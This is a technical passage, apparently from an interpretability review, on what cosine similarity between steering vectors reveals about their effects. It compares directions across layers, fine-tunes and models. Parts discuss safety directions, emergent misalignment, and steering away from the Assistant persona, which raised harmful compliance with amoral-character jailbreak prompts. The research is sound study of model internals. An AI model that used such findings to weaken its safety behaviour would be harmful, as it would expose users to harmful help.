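A simple model shows how much the cosine between two steering vectors predicts about their effects. Suppose m measures the behavior, such as the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the desired answer minus that of the other answer. Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the activation, which points in the direction that raises m fastest. Adding a short vector αv to the activation changes m by about α g · v, so among vectors of equal length, the effect is roughly proportional to cos(v, g).

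Suppose a researcher knows that u steers well and finds that v has a cosine of c with u. If a = cos(u, g), then cos(v, g) lies between

ac − √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)) and ac + √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)).

| Cosine of u with g | Cosine of v with g if cos(u, v) = 0.3 | Cosine of v with g if cos(u, v) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| 0.5 | −0.68 to 0.98 | −0.12 to 0.92 |
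| 0.1 | −0.92 to 0.98 | −0.52 to 0.68 |

If u points along g, the best possible steering direction, v has exactly c times the effect of u. But if u has a cosine of only 0.5 with g, the effect of a vector with a cosine of 0.8 with u could be anything from slightly in the wrong direction to much larger than that of u. If the part of v at right angles to u is also at right angles to g, v again has c times the effect of u.

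### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

In an extreme case, an experimenter started with a steering vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code when added at layer 8. The model is small, with 2,048 dimensions. He then searched for a vector orthogonal to the first that would produce the same activations at layer 16. He repeated the search, keeping each new vector orthogonal to all earlier ones, and found 1,558 vectors before their lengths shrank toward zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code. Later ones increasingly produced other kinds of answers, including refusals.

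One proposed explanation is that the model has a single true direction for code and each of the vectors overlaps with it a little. Let t be a vector of length 1 along that direction. For vectors u₁, u₂, … at right angles to each other,

cos²(u₁, t) + cos²(u₂, t) + … ≤ 1,

since each squared cosine is the share of t's squared length that lies along one of the vectors, and these shares can't add up to more than the whole. At most 11 orthogonal vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with t, because 12 × 0.09 is already more than 1. Across all 1,558 vectors, the root-mean-square cosine can be at most 1/√1,558 = 0.025, barely above the 0.022 expected for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. For 800 vectors, the limit is 0.035.

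Longer vectors can partly make up for a small cosine. The orthogonal vectors were up to about 20 long, compared with 7 for the original. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation 0.7 along t. The original vector would move it equally far with a cosine of 0.10. The single-direction explanation is therefore possible only if the original vector also had little overlap with t. It would also mean that moving the activation just 0.7 along t could make the model write code.

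The experimenter's tests of vector length only partly fit this explanation. When he shortened some of the orthogonal vectors from a length of about 20 to 7, the model stopped writing code and refused the request, as it normally would. This fits, because the shortening would reduce the movement along t from 0.7 to about 0.25. But averaging 20 of the vectors reduces the total length to 20/√20 = 4.5 and should leave the movement along t at 0.7, since each vector contributes the same amount. The average still produced a refusal, and averages produced code again when he scaled them back up to the original length. Length therefore seems to matter beyond the movement along any single direction.

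The vectors may instead have similar effects because later layers turn them into similar activations. The search selected for this similarity at layer 16, and it carried over to a different prompt, about feeding a cat. Layer 16 activations had high cosines with each other when the model was steered with different code vectors, but low cosines when it was steered with random vectors.

This convergence could be linear or nonlinear. If the layers in between acted as a matrix J that turned every vector vᵢ into the same change y, then

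vᵢ · Jᵀy = Jvᵢ · y = ‖y‖²

for every i. All the vectors would overlap with the single direction Jᵀy, and the same limit on squared cosines would apply. Either the overlaps are tiny and the vectors long, or the layers respond nonlinearly. The failure of the averaged vector suggests that nonlinearity plays a part.

The search optimized the vectors for one effect and required them to be orthogonal. It therefore shows that vectors with a cosine of zero can steer a model similarly, but not how often this happens with directions extracted from contrasting texts.

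### Can behavior identify a steering vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a later version of their paper on non-identifiability, argue that a vector's effect on the output can't single out one direction without further assumptions, for example that the true vector has few nonzero coordinates. For a small steering strength α, the model's logits change by about αJv, where the matrix J contains the effect of each activation coordinate on each logit. The *null space* of J consists of the vectors n for which Jn = 0. Adding any such vector leaves the result unchanged, because

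J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv.

Two vectors with the same effect can then have almost any cosine. Suppose v has length 1, n has length 2 and is at right angles to v, and adding n has no effect. Then v + n and v − n have the same effect, but their cosine is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6. Venkatesh and Kurapath found cosines of −0.54 to 0.32 between differences of means and principal components, which is possible even if both vectors steer equally well.

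The argument depends on how large the null space is. A model has far more possible tokens than activation dimensions, so J need not have a null space. J also changes with the prompt, and two vectors are fully equivalent only if their difference has no effect on the output for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from the directions in which activations hardly vary. They counted only 57 to 63 active dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But they used 200 prompts, whose activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95 percent of Llama's dimensions would have looked inactive however the model used them. A direction along which activations hardly vary can also still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that their null space coincides with J's.

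*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* tested model behavior after adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector v, and found that the altered vectors kept 95 to 100 percent of the original's effectiveness. But the sum still contains all of v, and its cosine with v is 0.71 if the added vector is as long as v. The result shows that steering tolerates a lot of added noise, but it doesn't show that an unrelated direction would work equally well.

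Two vectors that do nothing would also pass a test of equivalence, so it matters whether v changed the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured this as the distance between the logits with and without steering. They also measured how far the logits moved when they added the perpendicular vector to v, and the distance between the logits when steering with v and when steering with a random vector of the same length. The last column of the table is a prediction, explained below.

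| Model and trait | v against no steering | v against v plus perpendicular vector | v against random vector | Predicted distance to random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 147.0 |

Across five traits in each model, the perpendicular vectors moved the logits 54 to 105 percent as far as v did. They were therefore not in the null space, since vectors there would have left the logits unchanged.

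Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the perpendicular vector moved the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did. This would be expected even if there were no null space. Replacing v with a random vector removes the effect of v and adds the effect of the random vector. If the two effects are at right angles, the distance the logits move is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two effects, which is greater than either one. The last column estimates this distance by using the perpendicular vector's effect in place of the random vector's. The estimate is within 7 percent of the measured distance in nine of the ten cases and within 15 percent in the other.

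A large change in the logits also doesn't mean that the text became more formal or polite, since random vectors changed the logits too. These measurements cover only the differences of means, not the principal components. A better test would compare the trait score with each vector to the score without steering, then repeat this with the vector reversed. If steering with v and −v gives nearly the same trait score, v has little effect on the trait.

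*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that effective vectors can have low cosines with each other. Compared with no steering, vectors from all seven prompt formats raised the average logit of the desired answer relative to the other answer, yet the cosines between these vectors were as low as 0.07. Some of the low values probably reflect token position, because some formats recorded the activation at the answer and others just before it. In Braun's fuller analysis, the formats that combined several ways of eliciting the behavior had vectors with relatively high cosines, and their effects were also the most alike.

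### Agreement among pairs as a predictor of steering

The cosine between individual activation differences and their average predicts steering better than the cosine between two finished vectors. Braun and colleagues took the activation difference within each pair of contrasting answers and computed its cosine with the average of all the differences, which is the steering vector. Across 36 behaviors, a higher average cosine went with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired by lowering the relative logit of the desired answer. Steering backfired on about a third of all questions, but the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent between behaviors.

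Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it makes sense that steering works best when the same change separates the two answers in every pair. If the differences point in many directions, their average may suit few individual questions. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all differences for a behavior have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

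Sampling error doesn't explain most of this. At a ratio of 4, the average cosine between two individual differences is 1/16, but two steering vectors computed from separate sets of 250 pairs would have an expected cosine of 0.94. A steering vector can therefore be highly reproducible and still work poorly.

Vector length is a more serious alternative explanation for the size of the effects. When differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter. Braun added the vectors at their natural length, so behaviors with low agreement were also steered less strongly. The share of questions on which steering backfired is better evidence that direction matters, because for small steps, changing a vector's length changes the size of its effect but not the sign.

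In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the analysis on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the slope of the logit difference against the steering strength. Agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes, correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.69 to 0.82. Both measures still predicted steerability when they controlled for the dataset or the layer. The number of dimensions over which the differences spread predicted it only weakly. Length may contribute to these correlations too, since a longer steering vector raises the signal-to-noise ratio and, unless researchers rescale the vectors,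 the slope.

To find out why the measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations with a known concept direction and random noise from other features. Agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. They conclude that steering works to the extent that the vector approximates the true direction. But sampling theory already predicts that less noise brings the estimate closer to the true direction in simulated data, so the result doesn't show that a poor estimate is what makes steering fail in real models. Steering may fail because the behavior has no single direction, which is closer to Braun's interpretation.

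Raising the agreement doesn't necessarily improve steering either. When Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behavior before each question, the differences agreed much more closely. In the formats where the activation was recorded just before the answer, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs for most behaviors. Yet vectors from these formats didn't steer consistently better than the others. Every pair for a given behavior contained the same two instructions, so the agreement could reflect the wording of the instructions as well as the behavior.

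## Comparing cosines across layers, fine-tuned versions and models

Most of the cosines discussed so far are between two directions from the same layer of the same model. Researchers also ask whether a concept's direction changes with depth, whether fine-tuning moves it, and whether separate models represent the concept alike. They use two kinds of comparison, which are easy to confuse. In the first, they take the cosine between the same concept's directions in two layers or models, such as truth at layer 10 and truth at layer 20. In the second, they take the cosine between two concepts, such as truth and sentiment, at layer 10 and again at layer 20, then compare the two values.

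### Why the two comparisons can disagree

Suppose that at layer 10 the truth direction is (1, 0) and the sentiment direction is (0.8, 0.6). Later layers turn both by 90 degrees, so at layer 20 they are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between truth and sentiment is 0.8 at both layers, but the cosine between the truth directions at layers 10 and 20 is 0. The cosine between two concepts can also change a lot when each direction changes only a little. If two directions start at right angles and each turns 18 degrees toward the other, each has a cosine of 0.95 with its original direction, but the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.59.

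*Representations in Motion* (2026) uses the word "rotation" for a comparison of the second kind. It takes the cosine between a control direction and an experimental direction at each layer, then finds the largest drop from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. Both directions could turn a long way together without any drop in this cosine. Noise alone also produces a positive value, because the measure is the largest drop among many pairs of layers. The paper therefore compares it with the drop after shuffling the truth labels.

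*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of building steering vectors for risk-taking in four models. It takes the absolute cosine between each pair of vectors within a layer, then averages over layers and models. This works even for separately trained models, because each cosine compares vectors from the same model and layer. But unrelated directions have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.8/√d_eff, where d_eff is the layer's effective dimension. This mean is 0.16 at an effective dimension of 25 and 0.04 at 400, so layers with a low effective dimension raise the average.

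### How a direction changes from layer to layer

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if δ is the difference between class means at one layer and g is the same difference in the next layer's output, the difference after that layer is δ + g. Suppose g is 0.3 times as long as δ and at right angles to it. The cosine between the directions at the two layers is then 1/√(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96. If every layer adds a vector 0.3 times as long as the current difference and at right angles to everything before it, the cosine with the starting direction after k layers is 1.09^(−k/2). It falls to 0.65 after 10 layers, 0.42 after 20 and 0.27 after 30, even though the cosine between neighboring layers is always 0.96. Probe weights don't add up in this way, because they also depend on the covariance at each layer.

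Henry followed 17 concepts through 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the range of layers where the model assembles it. The directions turned substantially. The cosine correlated at −0.53 with the number of layers in the range, as we would expect if small changes accumulate. Dividing the layers into shorter ranges would therefore raise the average cosine even if the models stayed the same. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking how well each layer separates the two classes, which requires no cosine between layers.

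New contributions can point partly in the same direction as old ones. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared the leading directions of weight matrices in adjacent layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The main direction in which attention writes to the residual stream had an average cosine of 0.89 with its counterpart in the next layer. If new contributions to a concept follow these shared directions, the concept's direction changes more slowly than in the example. The main direction that attention's value matrices read was much less similar between adjacent layers, with an average cosine of only 0.13.

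A high cosine between neighboring layers is weak evidence that a concept persists. If a researcher labels the texts by coin flip, the resulting difference of means also carries over from one layer to the next, so its cosine with its neighbor could be 0.96 as well. Using separate texts at the two layers removes this shared sampling error. For unrelated differences of means from separate texts, the variance of the cosine is then about

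tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (tr Σ₁ × tr Σ₂),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices at the two layers. If both layers have an effective dimension of 25 and vary equally along the same 25 directions, the standard deviation is 0.2. If they vary along entirely different directions, it is 0.

Yao and colleagues argue that two layers aren't comparable just because they have the same width, and that moving a direction between them requires an explicit map. In the residual stream, the identity is a natural map because each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector written at layer 10 is still there at layer 11 unless something cancels it. This justifies comparing coordinates across layers, but it doesn't show that both layers use the direction in the same way.

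### What the same value means at different depths

Computing cosines within each layer avoids the problem of matching coordinates between layers, but the random baselines can differ. Suppose two concept directions have a cosine of 0.3 at both an early layer with an effective dimension of 25 and a later layer with an effective dimension of 400. The standard deviation of the cosine between unrelated directions is 1/√25 = 0.2 at the early layer and 1/√400 = 0.05 at the later one, so 0.3 is 1.5 standard deviations from zero at the early layer and 6 at the later one. Unrelated directions would have a cosine at least that far from zero in about one in seven pairs at the early layer and about two in a billion at the later one.

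A falling cosine can therefore become stronger evidence of a relationship. A drop from 0.5 to 0.2 between these layers would take it from 2.5 to 4 standard deviations, though the overlap would shrink from 25 percent of the squared length to 4 percent. A plot of cosine against depth is easier to interpret if it shows the range for unrelated directions at each layer.

### A reasoning direction and a safety direction

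Whitening is meant to make cosines from different layers comparable by evening out the variance at each layer. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses whitened cosines to study why fine-tuning on harmless reasoning examples can make a model less safe. Its safety direction is the mean activation after a refusal minus the mean after compliance, for 520 harmful requests. Its reasoning direction runs from incorrect to correct solutions of math and science problems. The paper compares the two directions at every layer of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

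| Layer | Whitened cosine, 3B model | Whitened cosine, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.471 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.138 | −0.015 |
| 10 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| 20 | −0.092 | −0.305 |
| 26 | −0.164 | −0.747 |
| 30 | −0.231 | (28 layers only) |
| 35 | −0.034 | (28 layers only) |

The cosine is negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues call the overlap modest but systematic, and infer that improving reasoning pushes activations away from safe behavior. However, neighboring layers share much of the same direction and are not independent tests, so the long run of negative values is weaker evidence than it seems.

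The strength of the whitening may also change with depth. Zhu and colleagues estimated each covariance matrix from only 600 texts, which leaves at least 1,449 of the 3B model's 2,048 dimensions with no estimated variance, and added a ridge of 0.001. They used the same ridge at every layer, but activations tend to grow with depth, so the ridge may weaken the whitening more in early layers than in late ones. Part of the change from 0.47 to −0.23 could therefore occur because the cosine is nearly raw in early layers and more fully whitened in late ones.

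The choice of texts could also explain the negative cosine. The correct solutions came from reference answers and the incorrect ones from the model itself, so the reasoning direction also points from the model's style toward that of the reference answers. The refusals all used one template written in typical assistant style. If that style resembles the model's, the cosine could be negative regardless of how reasoning and safety are related.

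Fine-tuning provides a more direct test. After it, the 3B model fulfilled 20 percent of harmful requests, up from 10 percent, and the 7B model fulfilled 25 percent, up from 13 percent. In the layers that Zhu and colleagues identified as most relevant to safety, the 7B model's activations moved consistently away from the safety direction, as the negative cosine would suggest. The 3B model's activations moved toward it at some of these layers and away from it at others, and the average movement was near zero, even though the cosine was negative at all of them. Penalizing movement along the safety direction during training brought the share of harmful requests fulfilled back down to 10 and 11 percent. This is evidence that the safety direction matters, but it doesn't show that its cosine with the reasoning direction caused the increase.

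### Fine-tuned versions of one model

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and usually changes them only a little. The fine-tuned model keeps the original's coordinates, much as one layer keeps those of the layer before, so researchers can meaningfully compute the cosine between directions from the two versions without first aligning them. They can check this by testing whether a direction from one version still works for classification or steering in the other.

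Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, ran such a test on versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during its original training. They extracted directions for four traits, including evil and sycophancy. The earliest usable directions, from the first 0.22 percent of training, had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, although directions from successive versions stayed similar to each other. The early directions could still steer the finished chat model toward these traits, which would be unlikely if training had scrambled the coordinates. The cosine of 0.3 may also understate the similarity, because early versions write less coherent text and so probably give noisier estimates of the directions.

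The best-known cosines between fine-tuned versions come from research on emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models fine-tuned on different kinds of narrow bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues concluded that different narrow datasets lead to a common representation of misalignment. They extracted these directions with the same method, so the high cosines don't conflict with the cosine of 0.04 they found between a difference of means and the direction that an adapter writes.

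Such high cosines can also have causes other than a shared representation. If researchers use the same questions to extract every direction, all the directions contain the errors those questions introduce. If they subtract the original model's activations, the directions also include any change that the fine-tuned models share, such as shorter answers or fewer lists. Comparing misaligned with aligned answers from the same fine-tuned model would remove a general change in style, but not a difference in style between the two kinds of answer. Random adapters, which gave a similarity of 0.11 in Nadaf's related comparison, don't control for style because they haven't learned any. A better control would be models fine-tuned on harmless advice in the same format.

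Li and colleagues tested the effect of format by rewriting some of the datasets as code while keeping their content. They also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. This dataset also causes emergent misalignment. The table gives the cosines between misalignment directions, averaged over layers.

| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Cosine |
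|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The direction for bad medical advice had a higher cosine with the direction for odd tastes in the same conversational format than with the direction for the same medical advice written as code. Format therefore explains much of the agreement between directions. Noise may explain some of the low cosines, because changing the format roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers, which could leave fewer examples for estimating a direction. Measuring split-half agreement for each direction would show how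 much noise contributes.

Li and colleagues removed directions from the model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction increased them to 15.3 percent. Noise can't easily explain these changes, because removing a mostly random direction would probably have had little effect. The cosine of 0.8 reflects a real similarity between models trained on similar kinds of conversation, but the similarity doesn't extend to emergent misalignment in general.

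### Why separately trained models have no common coordinates

Nothing makes two models that start from different random weights use the same coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves a model's function unchanged. For example, reversing the sign of the second coordinate throughout the model turns the truth direction (2, 2, 1) from the first section into (2, −2, 1). The cosine between these directions is 1/9, although the original and altered models give identical answers. After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine would typically be within about 0.03 of zero.

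Rotating a model's activations without changing its outputs requires the same rotation at every layer, because each layer adds to the output of the previous ones. This leaves cosines between layers of one model unchanged, but rotating only one of two models can give the cosine between their directions any value. Equal width makes it possible to calculate that cosine but does not make it meaningful.

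A fitted map can still relate the coordinates of two such models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied models with the same architecture that were each trained on a single language, with no shared parameters or training texts. They used translated sentences to fit a rotation from the English model's activations to the German model's. They then inserted rotated English activations into the German model while it completed factual sentences about capital cities. In most cases, the German model switched to the English model's answer.

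### Fitting a map between two models

To fit a rotation, a researcher runs the same texts, or translations of them, through both models. Let A and B be the centered activations of the first and second models, with one row per text. The singular value decomposition of AᵀB gives the rotation R that brings AR as close as possible to B. The researcher can then use R to rotate a direction from the first model and take its cosine with a direction in the second.

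A general linear map W can stretch and mix coordinates as well as rotate them, so it overfits more easily than a rotation. Suppose there are two texts and three dimensions, and the first model's activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). We can map them to (5, −2, 7) and (0, 3, 1) by making those vectors the first two rows of W, and the third row can be anything. This works for any two target vectors, even random ones. In general, if the rows of A and B are the two models' activations on n texts, and the rows of A are linearly independent, which requires at least n dimensions, then AW = B has an exact solution for every B.

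This makes a perfect match on the fitted texts uninformative. With 500 texts in 4,096 dimensions, W could match every activation exactly. It would then also map one model's difference of means exactly onto the other's, so their cosine would be 1 however the texts were labeled. Yao and colleagues cite a related result that applies when there are at least as many dimensions as texts. In that case, a similarity measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear change of coordinates can't be used to distinguish two full-rank sets of activations.

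A rotation is less flexible because it can't change the distances between texts. It can still fit too well when there are few texts, because a rotation can nearly match any set of nearly orthogonal activations of similar length to another such set. The fitted texts also don't determine the rotation along directions absent from their activations. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fitted rotations between languages from 750 claims in at least 3,072 dimensions. The undetermined directions held at most 1.7 percent of a new activation, and choosing a different rotation there changed the AUROC by less than 0.001. But a probe's weights can favor low-variance directions, so this ambiguity could affect them more than it affects activations.

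The match therefore has to hold on new data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on some concepts and tests it on others that share no word stems with the first set. As one control, it also fits a rotation after shuffling which concepts are paired. The shuffled rotation is just as flexible as the real one, so any advantage of the real one has to come from the correct pairing.

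A linear map must also treat differences and probes separately, for the reasons given in the section on inner products. If h_B ≈ Mh_A + b, a difference δ in model A becomes Mδ in model B. A probe needs the map in the other direction. If h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, then

w · h_A ≈ w · (Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c,

so the probe's weights in model B are Nᵀw.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model of different widths. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The transferred differences of means, used as steering vectors, kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect. Some of this gap arises because AUROC is compressed near 1. On a scale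 without that compression, probes kept 65 to 79 percent and still did better than steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases.

The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on new neutral texts, but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Weak steering could therefore come from a poor map or from a real difference between the models, and so could a low cosine after mapping. A high cosine needs a baseline from unrelated concepts sent through the same map, because a fitted map may push unrelated directions toward the parts of the target space that it predicts best.

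*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) got closer to native performance with rotations. Steering vectors translated from a Gemma model into a Llama model scored an average of 5.6 points lower on faithfulness across layers than the Llama model's own vectors.

### Comparing scores and tables of cosines

Researchers can also compare directions without a mapping, for example by running the same texts through both models, scoring each text with each model's probe, and correlating the scores. Each score is a single number, so the models can have different widths and coordinates. Within one model, this correlation is the Mahalanobis cosine.

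Two good probes for the same concept will have correlated scores even if the models have nothing else in common, because both scores correlate with the labels. If each score has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and the parts of the scores not explained by the label are uncorrelated, the correlation between the scores is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Computing the correlation separately among positive and negative texts removes this contribution. The correlation within each group shows whether the probes also tend to give higher scores to the same texts, such as the same true statements when the concept is truth.

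*Canonical correlation analysis* extends this method to several directions at once by finding the weighted sums of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly across models. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to align 23 models from four families, since neuron 100 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 100 in another. It can overfit for the same reason as a linear map, but Wang and colleagues lowered that risk by first reducing each model to a few dimensions related to the behavior they were studying.

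Another option is to make a table of the cosines among many concepts within each model and compare the two tables. Suppose the cosines for truth–honesty, truth–sentiment and honesty–sentiment are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 in one model and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in another. The values differ, but their order is the same. Three pairs are too few to conclude much, because their order would match by chance one time in six. Twenty concepts give 190 pairs, but these aren't independent, so the chance baseline should come from shuffling the concept names in one table and comparing the tables again.

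A rotation doesn't change any cosine in such a table, so it can match two sets of directions exactly only if their tables are identical. But every problem that affects cosines within one model also affects these tables. For example, if both researchers subtract activations from the same unusual neutral texts, both tables may contain the same artificial pattern.

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison with sentences instead of concepts. They used a measure that is 1 when two models have the same pattern of similarities among the sentences. Across 36 language pairs, it averaged 0.78 for matching translations and 0.17 after they shuffled the sentences in one language. Independently trained models can therefore have similar geometry even though direct cosines between them are meaningless.

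### The Assistant direction in 31 languages

Directions extracted in different languages within a single model share coordinates, so comparing them requires no map. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris extracted an Assistant direction in 31 languages from layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. They followed the method of Lu and colleagues, using 30 roles and 50 questions that they translated from English. In each language, they subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average default activation. This should largely cancel the effect of the language itself, which is the same in both averages.

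The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. It tended to be higher for languages with more pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive (rank correlation 0.77). The table groups the languages by their share of those pages. It also shows results from a second extraction method and the share of responses that a judge model accepted as full role-play.

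| Share of web pages | Mean cosine with English | Mean cosine, second method | Accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 0.846 | 0.918 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 | 0.860 | 68% |
| Less than 0.1% | 0.577 | 0.713 | 38% |

Noise explains little of the difference between Swahili and English. Directions from two independent runs had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the two languages had the same true direction, the expected cosine between them would be about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. The measured cosine was 0.378, and dividing it by 0.93 to correct for noise raises it only to 0.41. This correction may be too small if the repeat runs used the same translated prompts, because both runs would then share any translation errors.

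The judge accepted fewer responses in languages with little web text, so those directions came from less data. Yoo and colleagues repeated the analysis with all responses, and the correlation with web share stayed at 0.77. The tokenizer may also account for part of the pattern. It splits words into more pieces in less common languages, and web share and tokens per character each still predicted the cosine when the analysis included both. The order of the three groups was the same at all layers, although the gaps narrowed in later ones.

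Chinese was an exception. It has a large share of web pages, but its direction had a cosine of 0.62 with English and an average of 0.51 with the other 29 languages. Those 29 had an average cosine of 0.79 with each other, slightly higher than their average with English. One model translated each prompt into all the languages at once, which may have made the translations more alike.

Repeat runs give an estimate of the highest cosine to expect, but they don't show what cosine to expect between unrelated directions. In one of Lu and colleagues' models, an arbitrary role would typically have a cosine of at least 0.42 with the first principal component, which is close to the Assistant direction. If Qwen3-32B is similar, the Swahili value of 0.378 may be no higher than the value for an arbitrary contrast between characters. Yoo and colleagues also identified the words that each direction makes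 the model more likely to say. The top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages but "subsidies" in Swahili, so it is less clear that the Swahili direction represents the same thing as the others.

Yoo and colleagues tested in nine languages whether the differences matter for steering. They used harmful requests that told the model to play an amoral character. Without steering, the model gave harmful help 51 percent of the time. Steering away from the Assistant raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points more with a language's own direction than with the English one, averaged over strengths. That difference is a noticeable part of the total effect, which was about 7 points at one of the strengths. Steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful help to as little as 23 percent, and at high strengths the English direction worked about as well as the language's own.
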